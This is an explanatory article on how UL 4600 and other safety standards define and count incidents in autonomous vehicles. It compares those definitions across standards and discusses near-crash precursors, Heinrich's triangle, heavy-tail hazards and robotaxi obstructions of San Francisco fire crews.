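# Counting Unexpected Behaviour as an Incident in Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

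## What an incident is in the safety standards for autonomous systems

Safety engineers who work on self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines use the word *incident* for unexpected behaviour that is relevant to safety, even when it causes no injury or damage. The usage comes from a practice in which a developer writes an argument that the machine is acceptably safe, then treats what happens on the road as evidence for or against it. UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers this practice for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Standards in defence, aviation and workplace safety use other terms and set different thresholds, and some count only events that cause actual injury or damage.

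A driverless taxi might come to a street that a road crew has closed, pass the sign, drive the length of the closed stretch and leave at the far end without touching anything, because the crew has gone to lunch. Real vehicles on American roads have done similar things with worse results. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a robotaxi that dragged downed power lines and yellow barrier tape along a street, and another that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

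The car may have entered the closed street because its perception software did not recognise the sign, or because the sign had fallen over and the map service that should have passed the closure to the fleet was a day behind. Since the fault may lie outside the car, engineers use the term *item* for the whole product under assessment, which includes the vehicle and the software, infrastructure and support it relies on for safety. The *hazard*, a potential source of harm, was a car moving through a work site where nobody looks out for traffic. No *loss event* followed, meaning an event with a substantive adverse outcome such as death, injury, or damage to property or the environment.

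The developer had presumably left closed roads out of the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the designers built the system. The car could still drive onto a closed road, so someone has to argue that it won't. That argument belongs in the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that now publishes UL 4600, says a safety case for a fleet of autonomous trucks has to address thousands of questions, including what happens when mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian steps into the road.

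A safety case consists of *claims*, statements that must be true for the argument to hold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe the usual arrangement as a tree. The root claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports the narrowest. "The item does not enter closed roads" would be a low-level claim. The drive through the empty street falsified it, but as far as anyone can tell, the root claim still holds. Ratiu and colleagues expect this pattern. Low-level claims may fail more often than high-level ones, and with less serious consequences, because other safety mechanisms and margins stop the fault before it becomes a loss.

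### UL 4600 and what conformance shows

The full title is *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. Koopman was a principal contributor to the text. The voting panel that approved it has members from vehicle developers, suppliers, consumer advocates, universities, and state and federal government. The panel also includes people from aviation, rail, process control and military systems, which helps explain why the vocabulary differs from that of older automotive standards.

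UL dates the first edition of UL 4600 to April 2020 and the second to 15 March 2022. The third, dated 17 March 2023, added autonomous trucks to the scope (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). That edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still current. The American National Standards Institute, which sells it, marks it as the most recent, and UL's list of editions issued in 2026 contains no successor. The contributors had expected to revise the standard every year or two, so the third edition has been in place longer than they planned. It predates the changes to its core definitions that Koopman and Widen proposed in 2024. A public voting draft from December 2019 (UL, 2019) is still free to read at the Internet Archive and differs from the first edition only in minor ways.

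Conformance to UL 4600 is a modest achievement, as the people behind the standard acknowledge. The standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. It sets no performance criteria, pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it leaves the ethics of releasing a product to others. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, Koopman explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor's report gives the degree of conformance and need not reveal any of the safety case's contents.

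Even a perfect audit would leave some doubt about whether a system is safe. In the scope statement of the third edition, UL (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. When the first edition came out, Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that "acceptably safe" means an acceptably low loss rate, and that "it's not going to be zero".

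A developer that conforms to UL 4600 has built a safety argument that covers the required topics, and an independent person has checked how it was built. When the vehicles start work, it is still partly uncertain whether the argument is true. Koopman and Widen regard this as a real difference from the older automotive standards, which are based on the assumption that the developer has reached acceptable safety by release. Under UL 4600, the developer keeps collecting evidence in the field, and incidents are a large part of that evidence. Two conforming developers can keep quite different incident records for similar driving because each measures behaviour against its own claims.

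### The definition, part by part

UL 4600 defines an incident, in paraphrase, as unexpected behaviour of the item that bears on safety, whether or not a loss event followed. A developer who must demonstrate conformance should take the exact wording from the official text, which UL lets anyone read free online after registering. Commentators tend to use the word without quoting a definition. Koopman and Widen set out the standard's terms for safety, risk, loss and safety case but not for "incident", though they freely apply the word to events in which nobody was harmed. Ratiu and colleagues list "incident, loss, and near miss" as system-level events that a developer's indicators must capture, which would make little sense if every incident had to be a loss.

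UL chose the term "item" over "system" and "product" because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes that people don't ordinarily count as part of a car. For example, a route planner running in a data centre is part of the item. For vehicles that travel as a team, such as a platoon of trucks, the developer may define the whole team as the item.

In one of Koopman and Widen's cases, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network in part of San Francisco, and a group of robotaxis stopped on a street the concert did not involve. The vehicles may have been working properly. But if the developer relies on that network for safe operation, the network's failure appears as behaviour of the item, and the developer cannot dismiss the event as someone else's outage.

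Where a remote human operator drives the vehicle, the standard covers how the item responds to the operator's commands and how it transmits data back, but not whether the operator drives safely. The same division applies when a vehicle hands control to a person on board. UL gives the example of a vehicle that should never hand over control during a trip but tries to, with three seconds' warning. The attempt is a failure within the standard's scope, but whether three seconds would have been enough is a matter for another standard. This is a clear example of a harmless incident, because the passenger might ignore the prompt while the car drives on.

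In this framework, the safety case is the natural basis for judging whether a behaviour is unexpected. A behaviour is unexpected if some claim in the safety case implies that it would not happen, or would happen less often. Frequency matters because developers accept some unwelcome behaviour in advance. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the ODD but still has to deal with snow that no forecast predicted. The developer argues that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare in that location that the added risk from occasional stops is acceptable. One such stop is then expected behaviour. But if the developer had assumed one stop a winter and the fleet made ten, the number of stops would contradict the argument, even if each went exactly to plan. Developers catch this sort of drift with safety performance indicators, which are measured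 values with thresholds, tied to particular claims.

An event can also be unexpected because the developer never thought of it. Koopman and Widen describe how a perception system trained on too few examples of emergency-scene tape might classify the tape as a harmless scrap of plastic. The safety case need not contain any claim about tape. The event would instead disprove a broader claim, for instance that the item recognises places it must not enter, or that it notices when it has left its ODD. The second claim is especially hard to ensure, because the software has to recognise the significance of something missing from its training. This was rarely an issue with human drivers, because engineers could rely on them to stay out of conditions the vehicle could not handle. Koopman (2025), a set of slides, lists "who/what handles departure" from the operating environment among the issues that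 a complete safety case must settle.

The requirement that an incident "bears on safety" keeps the record from filling up with every oddity. UL places ride quality and fuel economy outside the standard, so a car that corners roughly has not had an incident. However, the same kind of behaviour can be a comfort problem in one case and a safety problem in another. A mildly jerky stop affects only comfort, but hard braking for an obstacle that does not exist, which engineers call phantom braking, raises the chance that the car behind will hit the vehicle.

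It also covers behaviour that looks cautious. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. In many of these cases, the vehicle made no dangerous movement. It met a situation it could not handle and stopped, as designed, but in doing so it blocked a fire engine or took up a crew's time. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed harm to a person in any of these cases, but they still treat them as safety problems because delaying an ambulance puts the patient at risk.

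The definition of an incident doesn't mention harm. UL 4600 covers harm under *loss*, and its definition of *risk* combines the probability of a loss event with its severity. Incidents and loss events can therefore occur together, but either can occur without the other. In one case from Koopman and Widen's collection, a robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and discarded the rear half, and the car drove into the rear half. This was both an incident and a loss event. If the bus had pulled away a moment earlier, the same tracking error would have been only an incident. If a driver runs a red light and hits a correctly driven robotaxi, the crash is a loss event, but the item may have done nothing unexpected. The developer would still investigate, if only to find out whether that is true.

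A *near miss* is an incident that could have ended in a loss event but did not. The term is narrower than "incident" because it excludes incidents that ended in a loss and those that could not have ended in one. How many incidents could not have ended in a loss depends on how broadly one reads "could", a difficulty that recurs in other standards.

The boundary between an incident and a loss is not entirely settled either. Koopman and Widen would widen the definition of loss to include damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", meaning the vehicle's negative effects on everyone else. Under that definition, the blocked fire engine is already a loss. They summarise the third edition's narrower definition as ranging from damage to property or the environment to human death, and a delay with no proven consequence is hard to classify as a loss under that wording. Someone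 comparing two fleets' counts of "incidents without loss" would need to know which definition each developer had used. The total count of incidents is more reliable for this comparison because it does not depend on how loss is defined.

### Where other standards put the threshold

The key terms in the two international standards that carmakers already use refer instead to what went wrong inside the vehicle or its design.

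The current edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, dates from 2018 and concerns *malfunctioning behaviour*, which it defines as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, not damage to property. A malfunction does not have to hurt anyone, but something must have departed from what the designers intended. If the taxi's specification did not cover closed roads and the taxi followed that specification faithfully, driving past the sign was not a malfunction. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

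ISO 21448, published in 2022, was written largely to correct that assumption. It covers *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can produce hazardous behaviour although no component has failed. The circumstance that brings out an insufficiency is called the triggering condition. The missing rule about closed roads is a gap in the specification, while a camera's inability to make out a sign against low sun would be a limit of performance. Engineers applying ISO 21448 therefore have to explain the drive down the closed street, which brings the standard close to UL 4600. However, they look for a cause that can lead to hazardous behaviour and concentrate on how the vehicle moves, whereas under UL 4600 the event itself is recorded before anybody knows the cause.

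MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, starts from the damage. It defines a *mishap* as an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or damage to the environment. The taxi that touched nothing had no mishap, but the one in the wet concrete probably did, provided the car or the concrete was damaged. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper, instead defines an accident by an unrecoverable loss of service, typically with material damage, financial loss and harm to people. A vehicle could therefore drive through a closed site without having an accident, provided it could continue operating.

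In Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses *accident* only for occurrences that involve death or serious injury, substantial damage to the aircraft, or a missing aircraft. An *incident* is any other occurrence in the operation of an aircraft that affects, or could affect, the safety of operation, so an airline's incident count excludes its crashes. By contrast, a developer who follows UL 4600 counts both crashes and harmless lapses as incidents, provided they began with unexpected behaviour.

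In workplace safety, an event can count as an incident even if it harms no one. ISO 45001, the international standard for occupational health and safety management, defines an incident as an occurrence at work that could or does result in injury or ill health. People often call the harmless ones near misses. The National Safety Council's *SIF Model Key Terms Definitions*, an American glossary, similarly defines an incident as an event in which an injury, illness or death "occurred or could have occurred". Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, defines an incident as an unplanned, uncontrolled event that under different circumstances could have resulted in an accident.

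| Standard or glossary | Term | What it takes | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Mishap | Unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or environment | Actual |
| *Safety First for Automated Driving* | Accident | Unrecoverable loss of service, typically with damage or injury | Actual loss, at least of service |
| ICAO Annex 13 | Accident | Death, serious injury, substantial damage, or a missing aircraft | Actual, or presumed if the aircraft is missing |
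| ICAO Annex 13 | Incident | Another occurrence that affects or could affect safe operation | Neither, though safety must be at stake |
| ISO 45001 | Incident | An occurrence at work that does or could cause injury or ill health | Actual or possible |
| Network Rail | Incident | An unplanned event that could have become an accident | Possible |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency | A gap in specification or limit of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour | Possible |
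| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning behaviour | A failure, or a departure from design intent | Neither |
| UL 4600 (paraphrase) | Incident | Unexpected behaviour of the item that bears on safety | Neither, though safety must be at stake |

The "possible" and "neither" definitions both depend on possible harm, since behaviour bears on safety only if behaviour of that kind can contribute to a loss. They differ in whether someone has to judge the kind of behaviour or the particular event. Under Network Rail's wording, somebody must decide whether this particular event would have become an accident if the facts had been somewhat different. The answer depends on how much the facts may be changed. The closed street held nobody for the taxi to hit because the crew was at lunch. The drive counts as a near miss if its time is shifted by an hour, but arguably as nothing if the time is kept fixed. A manager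 with a target to meet therefore has an incentive to keep the time fixed.

Under UL 4600, whether an event counts as an incident depends on the kind of behaviour involved. A developer can decide before deployment that driving into closed work sites is dangerous in general, and any such event is then recorded wherever the crew happened to be. Annex 13 comes closest to this among the older definitions, but its phrase "could affect the safety of operation" lets an investigator consider either the kind of behaviour or the circumstances of the particular event.

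### The rolling stop: unexpected to whom?

The word "unexpected" is a poor fit when the designers intended the vehicle's behaviour. In 2022 Tesla had to issue a safety recall to disable a feature of its driving automation after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, found that the feature could increase the risk of a crash. According to Koopman and Widen, the system was programmed to let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, in violation of traffic law. UL 4600 does not cover this driving because a human supervised the cars, but Koopman and Widen reasonably answer that a safety problem with a driver present can also occur without one.

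The car slowed, rolled through the stop sign and continued as programmed, so its designers saw nothing unexpected. Under ISO 26262 this was not a malfunction, because the behaviour matched the design intent. A safety engineer using ISO 21448 could call the specification insufficient, but only after deciding that rolling through a stop sign is hazardous, and the designers evidently thought it was not. Under MIL-STD-882E, a rolling stop that hits nobody is not a mishap.

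Other people, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb or a police officer, expect a car to stop at a stop sign. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and so improved safety overall. They think that many people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine that breaks traffic law as a matter of policy, and that a manufacturer whose car then struck an undetected pedestrian would face a claim of negligent driving. Koopman has since suggested that the public judges each crash by whether people believe they would have avoided it themselves, which has little to do with what the designer intended.

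If behaviour counts as an incident only when it surprises the designers, a developer can stop any behaviour from counting by writing it into the specification. This risk is realistic, since Koopman and Widen warn that users who care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to read definitions in whichever way costs least. But counting everybody's surprise would make an incident log useless, because it would include every driver surprised by a robotaxi ahead that keeps strictly to the speed limit.

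Measuring against the safety case partly avoids both problems. If the developer has claimed that the item obeys traffic law, a programmed rolling stop contradicts that claim and is an incident, no matter who wrote the code or why. This approach is weaker when the safety case makes no such claim or openly argues for rolling stops. UL 4600 gives the developer considerable latitude to define what "safe" means for the item, and it puts legal and policy questions out of scope, including what level of risk society will accept. A developer could in principle document the rolling stop, argue that the risk is acceptable, and record no incident.

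Koopman and Widen propose changing what a safety case has to show. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of *safety constraints*, which are limits that stakeholders impose on the system. Acceptable risk would be only one of these constraints. Traffic law would be another, so a rolling stop would breach a constraint regardless of its effect on collision statistics. The developer would have to identify the people who might be affected by losses and include their requirements in the safety case.

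Those definitions are still a proposal. A developer working under the third edition can get most of their benefit by making compliance with traffic law an explicit claim in the safety case, and by checking whether a claim is missing when a regulator, a fire chief or a pedestrian complains. In the rolling-stop case, that check would have shown that the software worked as designed but that nobody outside the company had agreed to the design.

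## Why events that harm nobody are counted

Investigating the taxi's drive down the closed street takes engineers' time, and the developer could reasonably ask why it should investigate when the car hurt nobody. Safety engineers give four reasons. First, the drive showed that something in the safety case was untrue. Second, it was partly luck that nobody was hurt. Third, losses are too rare for a developer to learn from them alone. Fourth, public roads produce so many unusual situations that a fleet will meet many of them for the first time in service. These reasons are not equally strong, and the third depends on an assumption that researchers have disputed for decades.

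### A harmless event can disprove a claim

The taxi's drive disproved the claim that the item does not enter closed roads, and the claim would be just as false if a worker had been standing there. Whether the road crew is on a break does not affect how well the perception software recognises signs. An engineer who waits for an injury before doubting the claim is waiting for information about where the workers were, which does not help determine whether the claim is true.

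This argument needs the least evidence of the four, because it would hold even if no harmless event had ever been followed by a crash. But a single event can refute only a claim that something never happens, not a claim about how often it happens. Suppose the developer claims at most one entry per 100,000 km, and the fleet records one in its first 50,000 km. A fleet that exactly met the claim would have at least one entry by then 39% of the time, so this entry doesn't refute the claim. Three or more entries in that distance would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so if the fleet records three, the engineers should stop believing the claim. Developers therefore do better to decide before deployment how many such events to allow than to argue about each one afterwards.

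The argument also does not show how much the false claim matters, and it does not work for a safety case whose claims are too vague to be proved false, such as "the item behaves cautiously near roadworks".

### How much of the good outcome was luck

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, writes that a potentially severe event is still a safety issue when it happens to cause no harm, because "Getting lucky doesn't scale." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in every hundred drives through a closed work site hits somebody. A pilot fleet that makes ten such drives has a 90% chance of hitting nobody, and its managers might conclude that these drives are harmless. With the same car, the chance of hitting nobody falls to 37% over 100 drives and below 1% over 500.

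That calculation treats each drive as independent, an assumption that favours a fleet whose cars all run the same software. Koopman and Widen point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a power cut affecting traffic signals, an overloaded mobile network or a botched software update could affect hundreds of cars at once. Human drivers are unlikely to fail together. A weakness that causes a harmless event in one car a week could therefore appear in cars across a whole city in one evening.

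Not every harmless outcome is luck, though. If a worker had stepped out and the taxi had braked, the outcome would have been partly due to a working safeguard, which the developer could expect to work again. Data on human drivers suggest that this is common. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers fitted cars with video cameras and motion sensors to record everyday driving. It defined a near-crash as any situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limits of what the vehicle could do, by any road user involved. Drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. When the conflict was with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of the 14 crashes.

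A near-crash often ends without harm because somebody reacted, and how much this should reassure a developer depends on who reacted. If a human driver swerved around the robotaxi, the developer can take credit for that in the safety case only if it has argued that other drivers will reliably do the same. Nobody had to react in the closed street, so that drive doesn't show whether the taxi would have braked for a worker.

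People are bad at telling luck from safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked for NASA, to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and clearly above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a dust storm threatened. Those who knew that earlier drives had come through such conditions without damage were more willing to drive on, although the stated odds of damage were no better.

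These were exercises on paper with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence about what experienced engineers do at work. NASA's acceptance of foam strikes on the Space Shuttle is a real case that fits the pattern. If a developer's staff see the taxi emerge unharmed from the closed street and never have to record the event, they may remember it as a sign that the car copes with closed streets.

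### Losses are too rare to learn from

If a fleet's losses occur independently at a true rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving N kilometres without a loss is e^(−λN). After N kilometres without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability equals 0.05. Setting e^(−λN) equal to 0.05 gives λN = ln 20, which is 2.996, or roughly 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

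To show a loss rate below 1 per 100 million km, the fleet has to drive 300 million km without a loss. If one loss occurs, the required distance grows to 474 million km.

These figures are realistic for deaths on the road. Koopman and Widen give rates of about one death per 74 million miles (119 million km) in the United States and one per 192 million miles (309 million km) in the United Kingdom. A fleet would need to drive more than 900 million km without a death to show that it has a lower death rate than the British average. At the time, robotaxi companies each claimed perhaps one to three million miles (about 2 to 5 million km).

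Even a much larger fleet provides little data on deaths. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman attributes 0.47 deaths to Waymo, an American robotaxi company. He divides each death by the number of vehicles in the crash, so a death in a three-vehicle crash counts as a third and one in a seven-vehicle crash as a seventh. He compares the total with a 63% chance that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles. Strictly, he should compare it with the expected number of deaths, which is at least one at the rate he assumes. But 0.47 deaths is too few to be informative against either baseline, and Koopman himself says there is far too little data for confidence in the long-term rate.

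By the rule of three, a fleet needs 300 million km of driving to test a loss rate of 1 per 100 million km. A hundred cars that each drive 200 km a day would take 41 years to cover that distance. The fleet can get a result sooner by counting *precursors*, events that can develop into a loss but usually don't. If one precursor in 1,000 becomes a loss, the same loss rate corresponds to 1 precursor per 100,000 km, which the fleet can test in 300,000 km, or 15 days of driving.

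This calculation holds only if the fraction of precursors that become losses is known and stays the same. If that fraction is r, a record of N kilometres without a precursor puts the upper bound on the loss rate at 3r/N. If r is actually 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, then 300,000 km without a precursor shows only that the loss rate is below 1 per 10 million km, which is ten times the limit the developer believes it has shown.

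Both parts of that condition are hard to meet. Developers can't measure the ratio without data on losses, which they lack, so they have to take it from another source, such as human driving, and it may not apply to a robotaxi. The ratio can also change. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every change of equipment, software or operating area can undermine a prediction based on past data. Developers can also change the ratio by trying to improve the indicator. Engineers who tune a car to brake less hard will lower its hard-braking count, but the car will crash more often if some of the stops they eliminated were for real obstacles.

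### Whether precursors predict crashes

The idea that small events predict large ones is much older than self-driving cars. In the 1930s H. W. Heinrich, an American industrial safety engineer, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* traces these figures to insurance data. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, notes that people call the ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate.

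*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates the theory's claim that less severe events outnumber more severe ones, in the shape of a triangle, from its claim that both have similar causes. The first claim is fairly uncontroversial, but a safety manager who hopes to prevent deaths by preventing cut fingers needs the second to be true.

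Yorio and Moore tested the theory on data from more than 25,000 establishments. They told the trade magazine ISHN that they found a triangle when they measured severity by the days of work an injury cost, but not when they used the American mine safety regulator's severity categories. The result therefore depended on the measure of severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) applied the theory to individual mines and found that less severe incidents could predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats. This helps an inspector choose which mine to visit, but it doesn't establish that less severe incidents and deaths share causes, since a badly run mine may have more of every kind of accident for separate reasons.

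Heinrich wrote in 1941 that the main causes of no-injury accidents are, on average, identical to those of major injuries. The 1980 edition of his book weakened this claim by allowing that the circumstances behind severe accidents might differ. *The Heterogeneity Principle* (Knipling and af Wåhlberg, 2019) collects the later criticism. Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, cites industrial programmes that reduced minor injuries far more than major ones, and argues that data on frequent incidents rarely reveal the causes of rare disasters. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, thinks the theory may hold for only some hazards and advises starting from the opposite presumption: "assume that the causes are different until proven otherwise."

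#### Near-crashes in ordinary driving

Traffic researchers adopted the same method and faced the same dispute. Naturalistic studies record few crashes, so Guo and colleagues asked whether near-crashes, which were about 10 to 15 times as common, could stand in for them. They required that near-crashes and crashes have the same or similar causes, and that their frequencies rise and fall together.

Guo and colleagues' results on the second requirement were encouraging. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23% higher frequency of crashes. Mileage may explain part of this, because people who drive more have more chances of both. The researchers could not test the causes directly, so they compared the factors that contributed to each event, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and found none that appeared only in crashes.

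The ratio of crashes to near-crashes, however, varied with traffic density, road alignment and surface condition, though it did not differ significantly between men and women, age groups, weather or lighting conditions. Pooling crashes with near-crashes made the researchers' estimates more precise but consistently understated how dangerous each factor was. They regard this as tolerable because the direction of the error is known. An underestimate is acceptable to a researcher asking whether fatigue is dangerous, but a developer who multiplies the number of precursors by a fixed ratio to get a loss rate has a harder problem, because the ratio for a dry, straight road may be wrong on a wet bend.

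Knipling and af Wåhlberg drew the opposite conclusion from the same study. Single-vehicle events, such as running off the road or hitting a parked car, made up 37 of the 69 crashes (54%) but only 59 of the 761 near-crashes (8%). They think this disparity alone disproves the idea that near-crashes represent crashes. In two large national investigations, the causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes differed so much that their causal profiles were negatively correlated, which supports this view.

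The mix of crash types and contributing factors also changes with severity. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3% of crashes without injury, 8% of those with injury and 15% of fatal ones. In SHRP 2, a later and larger naturalistic study, cars leaving the road accounted for 64% of the 597 most minor contacts but only 12% of the 98 most severe crashes. Anyone who studied the minor contacts to learn about the severe crashes would have spent most of their time on road departures, which made up few of the severe crashes.

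Both sides can be right, because near-crashes can carry information about which drivers and conditions are risky and still be a biased sample of crashes. The bias fairly clearly comes from how near-crashes are defined. Guo and colleagues required an evasive manoeuvre, so an event in which nobody noticed the danger could enter the data only if it ended in a crash. Similarly, a robotaxi does not brake for a hazard it fails to recognise, so a log of hard braking would not have recorded the drive through the closed street. UL 4600's definition avoids this particular bias, since the behaviour is an incident whether or not anyone reacted.

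Researchers have since tried to sort near-crashes by severity. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* explains that this is difficult because a near-crash involves no impact to measure and people's impressions of the danger vary. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) compared 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, scored by raters under a structured protocol, with crashes and normal driving. It concludes that near-crashes can inform safety models for high- and moderate-severity events, but it leaves their value for extreme crashes, which developers would most like to predict before any occur, to future research.

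#### Hard braking

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tried a simpler measure on a much larger scale. They compared hard braking by vehicles running Android Auto, Google's in-car system, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. After allowing for differences such as road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps, they found that segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. One freeway segment in the San Francisco Bay Area, where two busy roads merge, had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for Californian freeways.

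However, the association was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, a doubling of hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and little more than 1% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest traffic, infrastructure and driving habits as possible reasons. A developer who calibrated the relationship in one state and relied on it in the other would be badly wrong.

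The timing of the data is another weakness. The braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes mostly from earlier years, so the study shows that dangerous places stay dangerous, not that braking gave advance warning of crashes. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) concludes that harsh braking can give an early indication of elevated risk and help highway authorities find hazardous locations. Both studies are about places, and neither establishes that a robotaxi model that brakes hard more often than another on the same road will crash more often.

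Precursors are therefore reliable enough to help find problems, but not yet to certify that there are none. Pooling every harmless unexpected event into one total repeats Heinrich's mistake. A developer has the best chance of getting a usable ratio if it compares one kind of precursor with one kind of loss, such as entries into work sites with collisions with workers, and measures the ratio again after major changes.

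### The heavy tail

A test programme can find common hazards but will probably miss those that are individually very rare. There are so many kinds of rare hazard that a fleet keeps running into one or another. Engineers call this a *heavy tail*, after the long right-hand end of a statistical distribution. Koopman compares it to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly not include it, even though it is the reason people play.

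When there are many kinds of hazard and each is rare, fixing those found in testing can do little to reduce how often a fleet meets an unfixed one. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazardous situation and a fleet meets each kind once per 100 million km on average. The fleet then meets a hazard about every 10,000 km. In 10 million km of testing, it has about 1,000 encounters and sees roughly 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If the engineers fix all 950 perfectly, the fleet will still meet an unfixed hazard about every 11,000 km.

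Now suppose instead that there are only ten kinds of hazard, each of which occurs once every 100,000 km. The overall rate at the start is still one hazard per 10,000 km, but the testers will have seen each kind about 100 times and can fix them all before release.

Which of these is closer to real roads is an empirical question. Koopman and Widen say developers cannot ignore the possibility of a heavy tail, and note that it would undermine ISO 21448's assumption that developers can find enough of the hazards before release. Koopman has since made the stronger claim that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He also sees the industry's reliance on remote staff, who help when a car's software has low confidence about what to do, as an admission of this. That evidence is suggestive, but a company might keep remote staff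 for other reasons as well.

One reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary things can combine in rare ways. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A training set may contain many people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of this combination.

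Investigating an incident can reveal weaknesses that affect many situations besides the one in which it occurred. With a heavy tail, fixing 950 hazards may barely reduce the total, so fixing the one that took the taxi into a closed street will hardly matter. Koopman adds that retraining on a rare case does not always cure it. But the incident also shows whether the car detected that it was in a situation it could not handle, slowed down, or asked for help. These abilities protect it in the thousands of situations that nobody has listed. If the taxi drove down the closed street without doing any of these, that is a more important finding than the unrecognised sign.

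Harmless incidents also help to measure the tail. An estimate devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. In the example with 10,000 kinds, the testers would have seen about 905 kinds exactly once in 1,000 encounters, which implies about a 90% chance that the next encounter would be of a new kind. With only ten kinds, virtually none would have appeared just once, and the estimate would be close to zero. Counting only losses could not give this information, because if one encounter in 1,000 ended in a loss, the whole test programme would have produced one data point.

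### Fire crews in San Francisco

The San Francisco fire department made 74 reports of robotaxis getting in its way. None involved proven harm to a person, so a safety record based on injuries would have left most of them out.

"No proven harm" is weak evidence that the events were harmless. Proving harm would require showing that a delay of a few minutes left a patient or a burning building worse off, and it is rarely possible to know what would have happened without the delay. Even if all 74 events were harmless, 74 is too few to rule out a serious risk. The rule of three applies to counts of events as well as to distance, and here it gives an upper bound of 3/74, or about 4%. As many as one obstruction in 25 could therefore harm somebody, which would be a serious matter if the fleet went on to block hundreds of fire engines.

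The reports also show where events clustered. According to Koopman and Widen, 11 of the 74 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of the city, and they included a collision with a fire truck. The cluster is hard to interpret because the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so robotaxis there would meet more fire engines even if they behaved as they did elsewhere. An analyst would want the number of calls and the distance driven in each district. But analysts could not see the cluster at all without the reports of harmless events.

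### The view that only crashes matter

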